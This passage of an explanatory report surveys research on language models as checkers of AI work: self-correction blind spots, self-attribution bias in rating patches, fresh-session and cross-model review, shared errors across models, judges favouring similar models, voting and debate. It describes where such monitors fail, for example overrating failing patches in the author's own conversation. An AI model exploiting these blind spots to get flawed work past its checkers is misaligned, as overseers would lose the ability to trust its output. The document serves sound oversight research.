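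The simplest example is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected it when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when it appeared in the model's own reply. Since the model gave the right answer in the first case, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

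A blind spot score of 0% means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faults in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, scored 41.4%.

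Training seems to be the main cause of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples that developers use to teach models how to respond. In ordinary collections, the typical example contained none, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. The typical example contained 30 in one large collection of reasoning-model output and 170 in another. After Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model output, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

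Reasoning models, which have seen many such examples, usually had a blind spot close to zero, and some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's message. There were exceptions, such as a small reasoning model based on Llama that recovered from 91% of trivial errors in the user's message but only 46% of the same errors in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training. But every test item contained an error, so this figure doesn't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* counted changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and about a third of them made the answer wrong.

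The two versions also differ in whether the model has a reason to respond. A user who states that 1 + 1 is 3 will expect a response, but a model that has just given its answer has no particular reason to continue. Nobody asks the model to check for errors in either version, so the blind spot measures whether a model will volunteer a correction, not whether it would find the error in a review.

Most importantly for checking, Tsui planted the errors. When the models were shown their own mistakes as if the user had made them, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of their own mistakes that they knew enough to catch. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, or something else may have stopped them. Moving an error out of a model's reply helps a great deal when the model knows enough to catch it, but models often lack that knowledge for the mistakes they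 make naturally.

### Rating a patch in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did ask models to check their work. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partly on bug reports from real software projects. A model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the bug, and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's tests then showed whether it worked.

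The researchers collected ratings in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-session format, a user presented the patch in a new conversation.

Khullar and colleagues compared the formats using AUROC, a measure like the one in Phalod's experiment. Here it is the chance that a passing patch has a higher rating than a failing one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose three passing patches have ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and three failing ones have 7, 4 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a passing patch with a failing one, and the passing patch has the higher rating in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

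When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh session, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means GPT-5 rated a failing patch above a passing one about 1% of the time in a fresh session and 11% of the time in the same turn. The change in format raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones.

A checker usually approves work above a fixed score, so the shift can also change which work it approves. If the threshold in the example is 7, a failing patch that would have scored 5 in a fresh session is approved. Khullar and colleagues saw the same general pattern when models rated the risk of code and other actions instead of their correctness.

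The effect was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's good and bad patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even when they appeared in the conversation as its own earlier messages. Developers often test a checker on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere. Checking in the same conversation is convenient, and on such a set it can look as good as checking in a fresh session, so developers may miss the weakness until the checker starts judging its own work.

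Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In fresh sessions, ratings of insecure patches usually differed by less than half a point out of ten between prompts that named the model itself as the author, named another model, or named no author. Removing the author's name from a submission is therefore unlikely to help much if the checker still works in the author's conversation.

More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either, though the evidence for this is narrower. Khullar and colleagues tested it on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, by varying the amount of hidden reasoning it used when rating how harmful code was.

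That experiment and Tsui's measure different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models. But a model trained on examples full of "wait" may readily interrupt itself after a planted error and still overrate a finished patch that it produced by its own reasoning. Tsui's effect also appeared with errors the model hadn't made, while Khullar and colleagues' effect often disappeared with another model's code. Tsui's experiment may mainly measure whether a model points out an error, and Khullar and colleagues' how it judges work it is already committed to.

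The 0.99 is also a surprisingly good result for a self-check, and it may not carry over to other work, because the conversations were short and the researchers chose bug reports that a weaker model had failed to resolve. It also doesn't rule out the own-error effects in fresh sessions described in the previous section, since it compares GPT-5's good patches with its own bad patches, not with other models'.

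### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the conversation is the problem, the obvious remedy is to start a new one. Song's *Cross-Context Review* tested this on complete pieces of work. The experiment used ten Python programs, ten technical guides and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors added to each, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays, and another credited a communication standard to the wrong company.

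Opus 4.6 then reviewed every piece under four conditions. In the table, F1 combines the two columns before it.

| Condition | What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, output only | The work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Single review, same session | The work and the whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, output and request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
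| Second review, same session | The work, the conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper concluded that a fresh session that saw only the output beat all three alternatives. This conclusion came from the first of three runs, where the fresh session scored 37.2% and the single same-session review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the fresh session scored lower than the same-session review, at 25.0% versus 28.6%.

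While reusing the data, Song also found a problem with the third run of the single same-session review. The script that saved the results already contained 92% of the findings word for word, so Song could not confirm that the findings were the model's unedited output. After Song removed that run, the fresh session's advantage over a single review in the same session was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). Its advantage over the fresh session that also saw the request was borderline (p = 0.057).

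Fresh-session reviews kept their advantage over a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). A new session therefore seems better for anyone who wants another review. A model that can see its first review tends to add findings that match none of the known errors. Even this comparison is confounded, because the same-session reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, and the fresh ones were in English. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the score, since the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

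Another reason the experiment may understate the value of a fresh session is that the errors were added after the work was finished, so the conversation probably contained no mistaken reasoning that led to them. In the refund example, the conversation is dangerous because it states the false assumption. When the error is planted, a same-session reviewer has no such statement to mislead it, and may even benefit from knowing what the author intended. Khullar and colleagues, who used patches that had failed naturally, found a much clearer benefit from a fresh session.

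All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Findings that described real problems nobody had planted also counted as false, so the precision figures are probably a little too low. The next section covers Song's follow-up with other companies' models.

### A wrong answer still in view

A fresh session removes the author's reasoning, but the checker still sees the output, and a wrong output can mislead it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving reasoning models a problem along with a failed attempt at it. The prompt told the model to verify the attempt before writing its own solution. The attempts came from a few strong open models, so the model was usually checking another model's work.

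On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each, accuracy changed as follows.

| Model | No attempt shown | One failed attempt shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

When shown a failed attempt, most open models scored around 10 to 20 points lower on competition mathematics, and the drop was larger on some other tasks. The strongest models lost little, and on another set of problems GPT-5 scored about a point higher with the failed attempt.

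Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24 to examine what the models took from the attempts. The player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so a program can compare the structure of different solutions. After seeing a failed attempt, models wrote solutions that resembled it more closely than the ones they wrote without seeing it. They were starting with the same approach rather than simply copying the answer.

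Accuracy still dropped on most of the tests when the researchers told the model that the attempt was wrong and warned it not to copy. In cases where the models had worked out for themselves that the attempt was wrong, some did about as well as they had without seeing it, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

This matters most when an author revises a draft that a checker has rejected, because a correct rejection may not be enough to produce a good revision. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round when it repeatedly revised its previous answer, but rose when it made separate attempts and took a majority vote. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done if they only had to pass or reject the draft, because they always had to solve the problem too.

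### Tests that inherit the code's error

When a model writes tests for its own code, the tests can repeat its mistake, as the refund example showed. One reason is that the model may take the expected values from the code it has just written.

A bug in a widely used Java library shows how this happens. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes the method `StringUtils.equals`, which should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, whatever type of object Java stores them in. For example, "abc" in a String should count as equal to "abc" in a StringBuilder.

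The faulty version calls Java's built-in comparison for Strings, which returns "true" only if both objects are Strings, so here the method returns "false". A model that reads this code while writing tests can work out the result, mistake it for the intended behaviour, and write a test that expects "false". That test will pass, but it will fail if a programmer later fixes the method, making the fix look like a mistake.

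Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often models catch faults in code they have written. Five models wrote ten solutions to each of several hundred or more programming tasks in three standard collections. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one of the collection's own tests, and dropped any that failed more than half of those tests. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The experiment therefore concentrates on subtle faults, and a test suite would catch more of the faults in an ordinary batch of code.

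In one setup, the user asked the model for tests while the faulty code was still in the conversation. In the other, the model wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct reference solution.

Tests that followed the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The difference ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across the five models and was statistically significant for each. The difference was similar for models with and without extended reasoning.

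The second arrangement, often described as writing the tests first, may work because the model wrote the tests without seeing any code, rather than because it wrote them first. It could have written them just as well after another session had written the code, as long as it didn't see that code. When Konstantinou and colleagues gave a fresh session both the description and the code, detection was 13 points lower on average than with the description alone. With the code alone, detection fell only about two points further. When the models could see the code, they seem to have based most of their expectations on it.

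Asking models to reason step by step before writing the tests, or to do a round of verification afterwards, didn't close the gap. Verification raised the number of tests Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from 4,374 to 7,789, but those tests still detected fewer faults than the smaller set based on the description.

A test triggers a fault when it uses an input on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently. Tests written with the code in view often triggered faults but missed them because they had the wrong expected result, the same mistake as in the Java example. Tests based on the description detected the most faults, although they often triggered fewer.

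Even without the code, the models missed three-quarters of these faults. A model that misreads a description when writing the code may misread it again when writing the tests. The medical models in the previous section similarly repeated their errors when they solved a problem from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with bugs that the models had not written. They used 318 faulty methods from open-source Java projects and the developers' later fixed versions. Eleven models wrote tests from either the faulty or the fixed version, and two of them did so both with and without extended reasoning. The researchers ran every test on both versions. They called a test misguided if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the fixed code, and effective if it did the opposite.

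| Code shown to the model | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

When the models could see the faulty code, they wrote more tests that accepted the bug as correct than tests that exposed it. Most of the other tests missed the bug, failed on both the faulty and fixed versions, or didn't run. In practice, nobody can choose to show the models the fixed version instead, but the comparison shows how much seeing the faulty code worsens their tests.

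An earlier study had counted every test that passed on faulty code as misguided. Zhao and colleagues found that this greatly exaggerates the problem. About 94% of such tests also pass on the fixed code, because faulty programs usually behave correctly on most inputs.

Models with extended reasoning did worse on the faulty code. On average, 4.6% of their tests were misguided, compared with 2.9% for the others, and a smaller share were effective. The models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. A model that is good at working out what code does will write tests that match the code's behavior, including its bugs.

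Human developers wrote these bugs, so the effect can't depend on a model favouring its own work, and seeing the code is enough to cause it. Zhao and colleagues also had the models briefly describe what each faulty method was meant to do, then write tests from the description with the code removed. The tests exposed the bugs in an average of 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45. When the code stayed in view next to the description, the average was only 52.

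Coverage, a common measure of test quality, does not reveal this problem. It is the share of the code that runs during the tests, and in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues it was above 95% for the tests that followed the faulty code, even though they missed most of the faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), by the same three researchers who studied the Java bugs, examined coverage more widely, using 101,123 generated tests. Coverage was useful for comparing models when the code was already correct and the tests were meant to catch future mistakes, but when the code might already contain a bug, coverage did not reliably indicate which tests would find it.

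## Experiments: a different model as checker

A fresh session hides the author's reasoning from the checker, but if both run on the same model, they still share any mistaken beliefs from training. In the previous section, models that wrote tests without seeing their own faulty code still missed three-quarters of the faults. The obvious alternative is to check with another company's model, but how much this helps depends on how often separately trained models make the same mistakes.

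### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. A leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

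When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 12.7% for random picks. Nearly every pair of models matched more often than random picks would have.

Two models with little else in common may still choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because people who write test questions try to make the wrong options tempting. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

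Suppose a checker works out its own answer to each question and passes the author's answer if the two match. If the checker also gets half of the author's missed questions wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it passes) is 30%. It also rejects the author's right answer whenever its own is wrong. Kim and colleagues saw both effects when they used one model's answers to mark other models. This judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

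In a regression on the Hugging Face questions, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. In the Helm regression, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The models best suited to check a strong model's work are therefore the most likely to share its mistakes.

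Models from different companies may still be much the same. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will be right together or wrong together on 82% of them. For two models at 50%, the figure is only 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed this effect with a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

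CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the figure for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, then

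expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

The last term is the chance that both models pick the same wrong option. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A value of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas some older measures counted them as agreement because they compared only whether each model was right or wrong.

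Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate accuracy and similarity. Nine judge models marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions came with answer options, Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Unless Qwen2.5-7B did much better without options, the judge passed about half of the smaller model's wrong answers.

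Even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the judged model's accuracy, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The correlation between score and similarity was 0.35 to 0.45 for judges with at least 32 billion parameters and 0.60 to 0.65 for smaller ones. The higher scores may come from false beliefs that the judge and the judged model share, rather than from favouritism. Goel and colleagues note that proving similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

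Finally, they sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend isn't just due to good models being right together. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend either.

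### Votes across models

If several good models erred independently, their majority vote would usually be right more often than the best of them. Two studies from 2026 tested this with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 305 four-option legal questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave nine models from seven families three tests of everyday inference, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models also judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

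| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Inference, first test, 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Inference, second test, 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Inference, third test, 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply, 9 models | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after marking the answers. The Colombian vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points above their average of 74.6%, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from it.

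But the gain was much smaller than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. On the first inference test, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

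Choosing models from different families made little difference there. The correlation between two models' errors was only 0.05 higher within families than across them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where judges labelled product data and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even so, the panel beat each of its members, so a vote can beat the best model even when errors are correlated.

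Models that got a Colombian law question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" nearly all the answers but that voting fails to recover them. The 98.4% is weak evidence for this, because if all 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

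*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares models' answers to 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With options, at least one model was right on every question. When the models had to answer in their own words, they all failed on the same ten questions, so no vote among their answers could have been right on those. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, which limits the accuracy of any vote or other choice among their answers to 94.8%.

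The best single model solved 83.6% of those problems, so a system that always picked a model with the right answer could still gain about 11 points. But in a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four methods of choosing a model for each question, and none reliably beat using the best model throughout. One method gave GPT-5-mini the question and a summary of every model's strengths, and GPT-5-mini chose the best overall model every time.

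### Estimates that miss in the same direction

Errors are more likely to cancel in numerical estimates, because one model may guess too high and another too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* with Fermi problems, whose answers people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions.

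The researchers split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random variation between its attempts. Averaging many attempts removes the variation but not the average error. The average error was much larger, so a team of 30 copies typically had only 1.7% less error than a single agent.

Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and at 0.59 between attempts by different models. By the effective-number formula, 30 attempts by one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and 30 by different models are equivalent to 1.65. The models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. This common tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that repeated attempts shared, and mistakes in the answer key didn't seem to explain much of the rest.

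When five models of similar accuracy worked together, their error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixed teams tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were small and worked without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for stronger models.

### Choosing models that differ

If company names are a poor guide to independence, a team could try to measure it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) does this without using any correct answers. The researchers collected replies by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies in pairs, as in a zip file. Two texts take up less space when compressed together if they share many patterns. The researchers repeated this after scrambling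 the order of the bytes (roughly, the characters) in each reply, then removed the part of the original result that the scrambled texts could predict. What remained reflected how the models ordered and structured their text.

Pairs of models whose replies had less structure in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was weak. The correlation averaged −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it shrank to about −0.11 with a better measure of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structural difference was held fixed.

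The measure still had some practical value. Tieman and Markou used it to select groups of five models and compared their majority votes with those of equally capable groups. Per 100 questions, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers instead of 12.7 and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6.

### A second reviewer for complete pieces of work

In October 2026, Song reported an experiment on reviewers, which have to find the errors in something another agent wrote rather than answer a question as voters do. The experiment included the four kinds of review by Claude Opus 4.6 described in the previous section. It also included reviews of the same 30 pieces of work, with the same 150 planted errors, by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These three models worked in fresh sessions, some with the original request and some without it. Each piece was reviewed three times under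 each of the ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions.

The table shows the F1 score for each reviewer.

| Reviewer in a fresh session | Output only | Output and request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the work | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of the other models differed significantly from Opus reviewing the output alone, but they found partly different errors. In the first run with the output alone, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7% of the errors. Two Opus reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only to 58.0%.

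GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was different from Opus, or because it was a better reviewer. If only skill mattered, two GPT-5.4 reviews should find at least as many errors as one review from each model. Song could make this comparison on 145 errors. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of them, and the mixed pair found 82. The difference was not statistically significant, so much of the 14-point gain could have come from replacing an Opus review with a better one.

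Opus wrote all the work, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 was the more useful reviewer because it differs from the author or because it is more skilled. A better experiment would also have both models review work written by GPT-5.4. Opus should be the more useful reviewer of that work if the difference matters more, while GPT-5.4 should keep its advantage if skill does. The models also ran in different software with different built-in instructions, which could explain the gap too.

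The results varied with the type of work. On code, Opus had an F1 of 40.7% when reviewing only the output, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On technical guides, all six conditions with another company's model beat all four with Opus. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each type of work had only ten pieces.

There are also problems with the data:

- The 56.7% and 42.7% are the highest totals that any combination of runs produced. Across all the combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0–42.7%. The ranges don't overlap, but they reuse the same few runs.
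- The Opus records contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. For GPT-5.4, there is no record of which folder its software could read. None of its findings mentioned the answer files, but this doesn't prove that it had no access to them.
- The language problem from the previous section applies here too. In the first run, 20 of the 30 Opus reviews were in English and most of the other models' reviews were in Korean, so the scoring program may have given Opus too little credit.
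- The program could count an error as found because the reviewer named the right line, even if the reviewer's complaint was about something else. Nobody checked the matches by hand.
- Song left out 14 sessions with other companies' models that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. Counting them as reviews with no findings lowers GPT-5.4's F1 with the request from 32.3% to 30.9%.

Song also tried the comparison on older, public data, in which models had looked for errors in 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. A mixed pair of checkers found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than two checks by the model that wrote them, and the difference was not significant. The mixed pair caught more errors and raised more false alarms on GPT-4's responses, and fewer of both on Llama's, so the second model may simply have been stricter or more lenient without detecting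 anything new.

### A weaker but different checker, or a stronger but similar one

An error gets through when the author believes it and the checker accepts it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this with 15 open-weight models that judged the same true and false statements. If one model accepts a share a of the false statements, the other accepts a share b, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

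P(both accept) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

This is the earlier formula for two checkers, extended to models with different error rates. Take an author that accepts 30% of false statements:

| Checker | False statements it accepts | Correlation with the author | False statements that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and very similar | 20% | 0.60 | 17.0% |
| Much weaker and very different | 40% | 0.20 | 16.5% |
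| Strong, from the same family | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| Slightly weaker, from another family | 25% | 0.26 | 12.7% |

If the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.20, the different checker could make twice as many errors and still be about as useful. The last two rows use the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families. At those correlations, the checker loses its whole advantage if it accepts 25% of false statements instead of 20%. They used a simple classifier to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

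Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far larger spread than the difference between families. A developer would therefore learn more by testing particular checkers on the author model's known errors than by assuming that a checker from another company is independent.

The experiments with votes and reviews also show how much the models' skill matters. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On the harder questions, a group's majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. In Song's experiment, Gemini Flash, a small model, was no better than Opus at reviewing Opus's work.

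A less capable checker may also object to correct work. Of the 1,995 findings by other companies' models that matched no planted error, 136 seem, based on a keyword count, to have been claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Song suggests that the reviewers had not learned about these features in training.

Using different models helps more when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared the combined answers of three models of similar accuracy with those of three attempts by the best model. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and its members' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for attempts by the same model. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. The average result is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that checks by a model from another family add more than self-checks. If two checkers are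 about equally accurate, the one less like the model that did the work is the better choice, but a large gap in skill usually matters more.

### From multiple choice to long reviews

Multiple-choice results don't directly show what share of errors a reviewer would miss. With only a few wrong options, two models will often pick the same one, whereas in a long program they would rarely make the same mistake by chance. But a reviewer can overlook a mistake it wouldn't have made itself, so even a model quite different from the author can let the error through.

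A test question also identifies the disputed point, whereas a reviewer reading a long document may skim past a sentence it would have rejected if asked about it. The errors it misses can vary between sessions, so a second review by the same model may find new ones. In Song's experiment, when two Opus sessions saw only the output, an average of 52% of the errors found by either were found by both. The figure was 46% for an Opus session and a GPT-5.4 session that also saw the request.

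Song's numbers for the mixed pair also allow a rough estimate of how correlated the two models' misses were. If Opus and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 of the 150 between them. They found 85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. This is lower than many of the correlations from multiple-choice tests, but mistakes by the scoring program could have lowered it, and the planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally.

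Most of these tests also gave the models no way to look anything up. A checker that can open the shop's table, for example, depends less on its prior assumptions about refunds.

Shared beliefs matter most when the checker can rely only on its memory, for example when it reviews a legal argument without access to the law. Multiple-choice tests can still help identify a good checker for such work. Manrique and colleagues found that models ranked in almost the same order on multiple-choice and written legal questions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the same tests can make a checker look far more reliable than it is. The best model chose the right option 90.5% of the time, while no model's written answers averaged more than 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

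## Experiments: agents that debate and vote

Agents in a plain vote don't see one another's answers, so an agent that is wrong never sees a better argument. In a debate, agents read one another's answers before they vote, and designers hope this will help them notice their mistakes and change their answers.

### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) follows the same steps:

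1. Each agent answers the question on its own and gives its reasoning.
2. Each agent gets the question again, together with the other agents' latest responses.
3. Each agent writes a new response, which may keep or change its answer.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. A program takes the most common final answer.

A debate among five agents with two rounds of revision takes 15 model calls. Voting on the agents' first answers, before any discussion, takes only five. The debate is therefore worth running only if it beats that vote, not just a single agent.

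### Debate against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using seven sets of questions that covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. Each debate used five copies of one small model. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
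| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the gap came mainly from the two mathematical sets. On the arithmetic questions, the first vote was right 99% of the time, and the vote after two rounds of debate was right 76% of the time. On most of the other sets, debate did as well as the first vote or slightly better. With three GPT-4 agents, debate made little difference on four of the sets.

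Some of the advantage that earlier studies found for debate may come from how they extracted answers from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues used one earlier study's method, which marked many correct responses as wrong, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. Voting won by 94% to 89% when they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format.

Debate also takes more computation. In one set of results from *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), debates used two to six times as much text as a single agent. Their accuracy was within about two points of the single agent's on three benchmarks and about three points lower on a fourth.

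### Why expected accuracy stays flat

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of the agents' beliefs. For each possible answer, an agent has a number that works like a tally of the evidence for it. If a is the right answer's number and S is the sum of the numbers for all the answers, the agent's belief in the right answer is p = a/S, which is also the chance that it gives that answer.

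In each round, the agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the tally of each answer it sees. If all the agents have the same belief p, then on average np of those answers are right. So

expected new belief = (a + np) / (S + n) = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but on average stays the same. Similarly, a single debate can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but across many debates these movements cancel out.

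Take three identical agents and a yes-or-no question. Each agent starts with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief is 60%. A vote on their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one exchange, there are four possibilities:

| Right answers in the first round | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
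| 3 | 21.6% | 75% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
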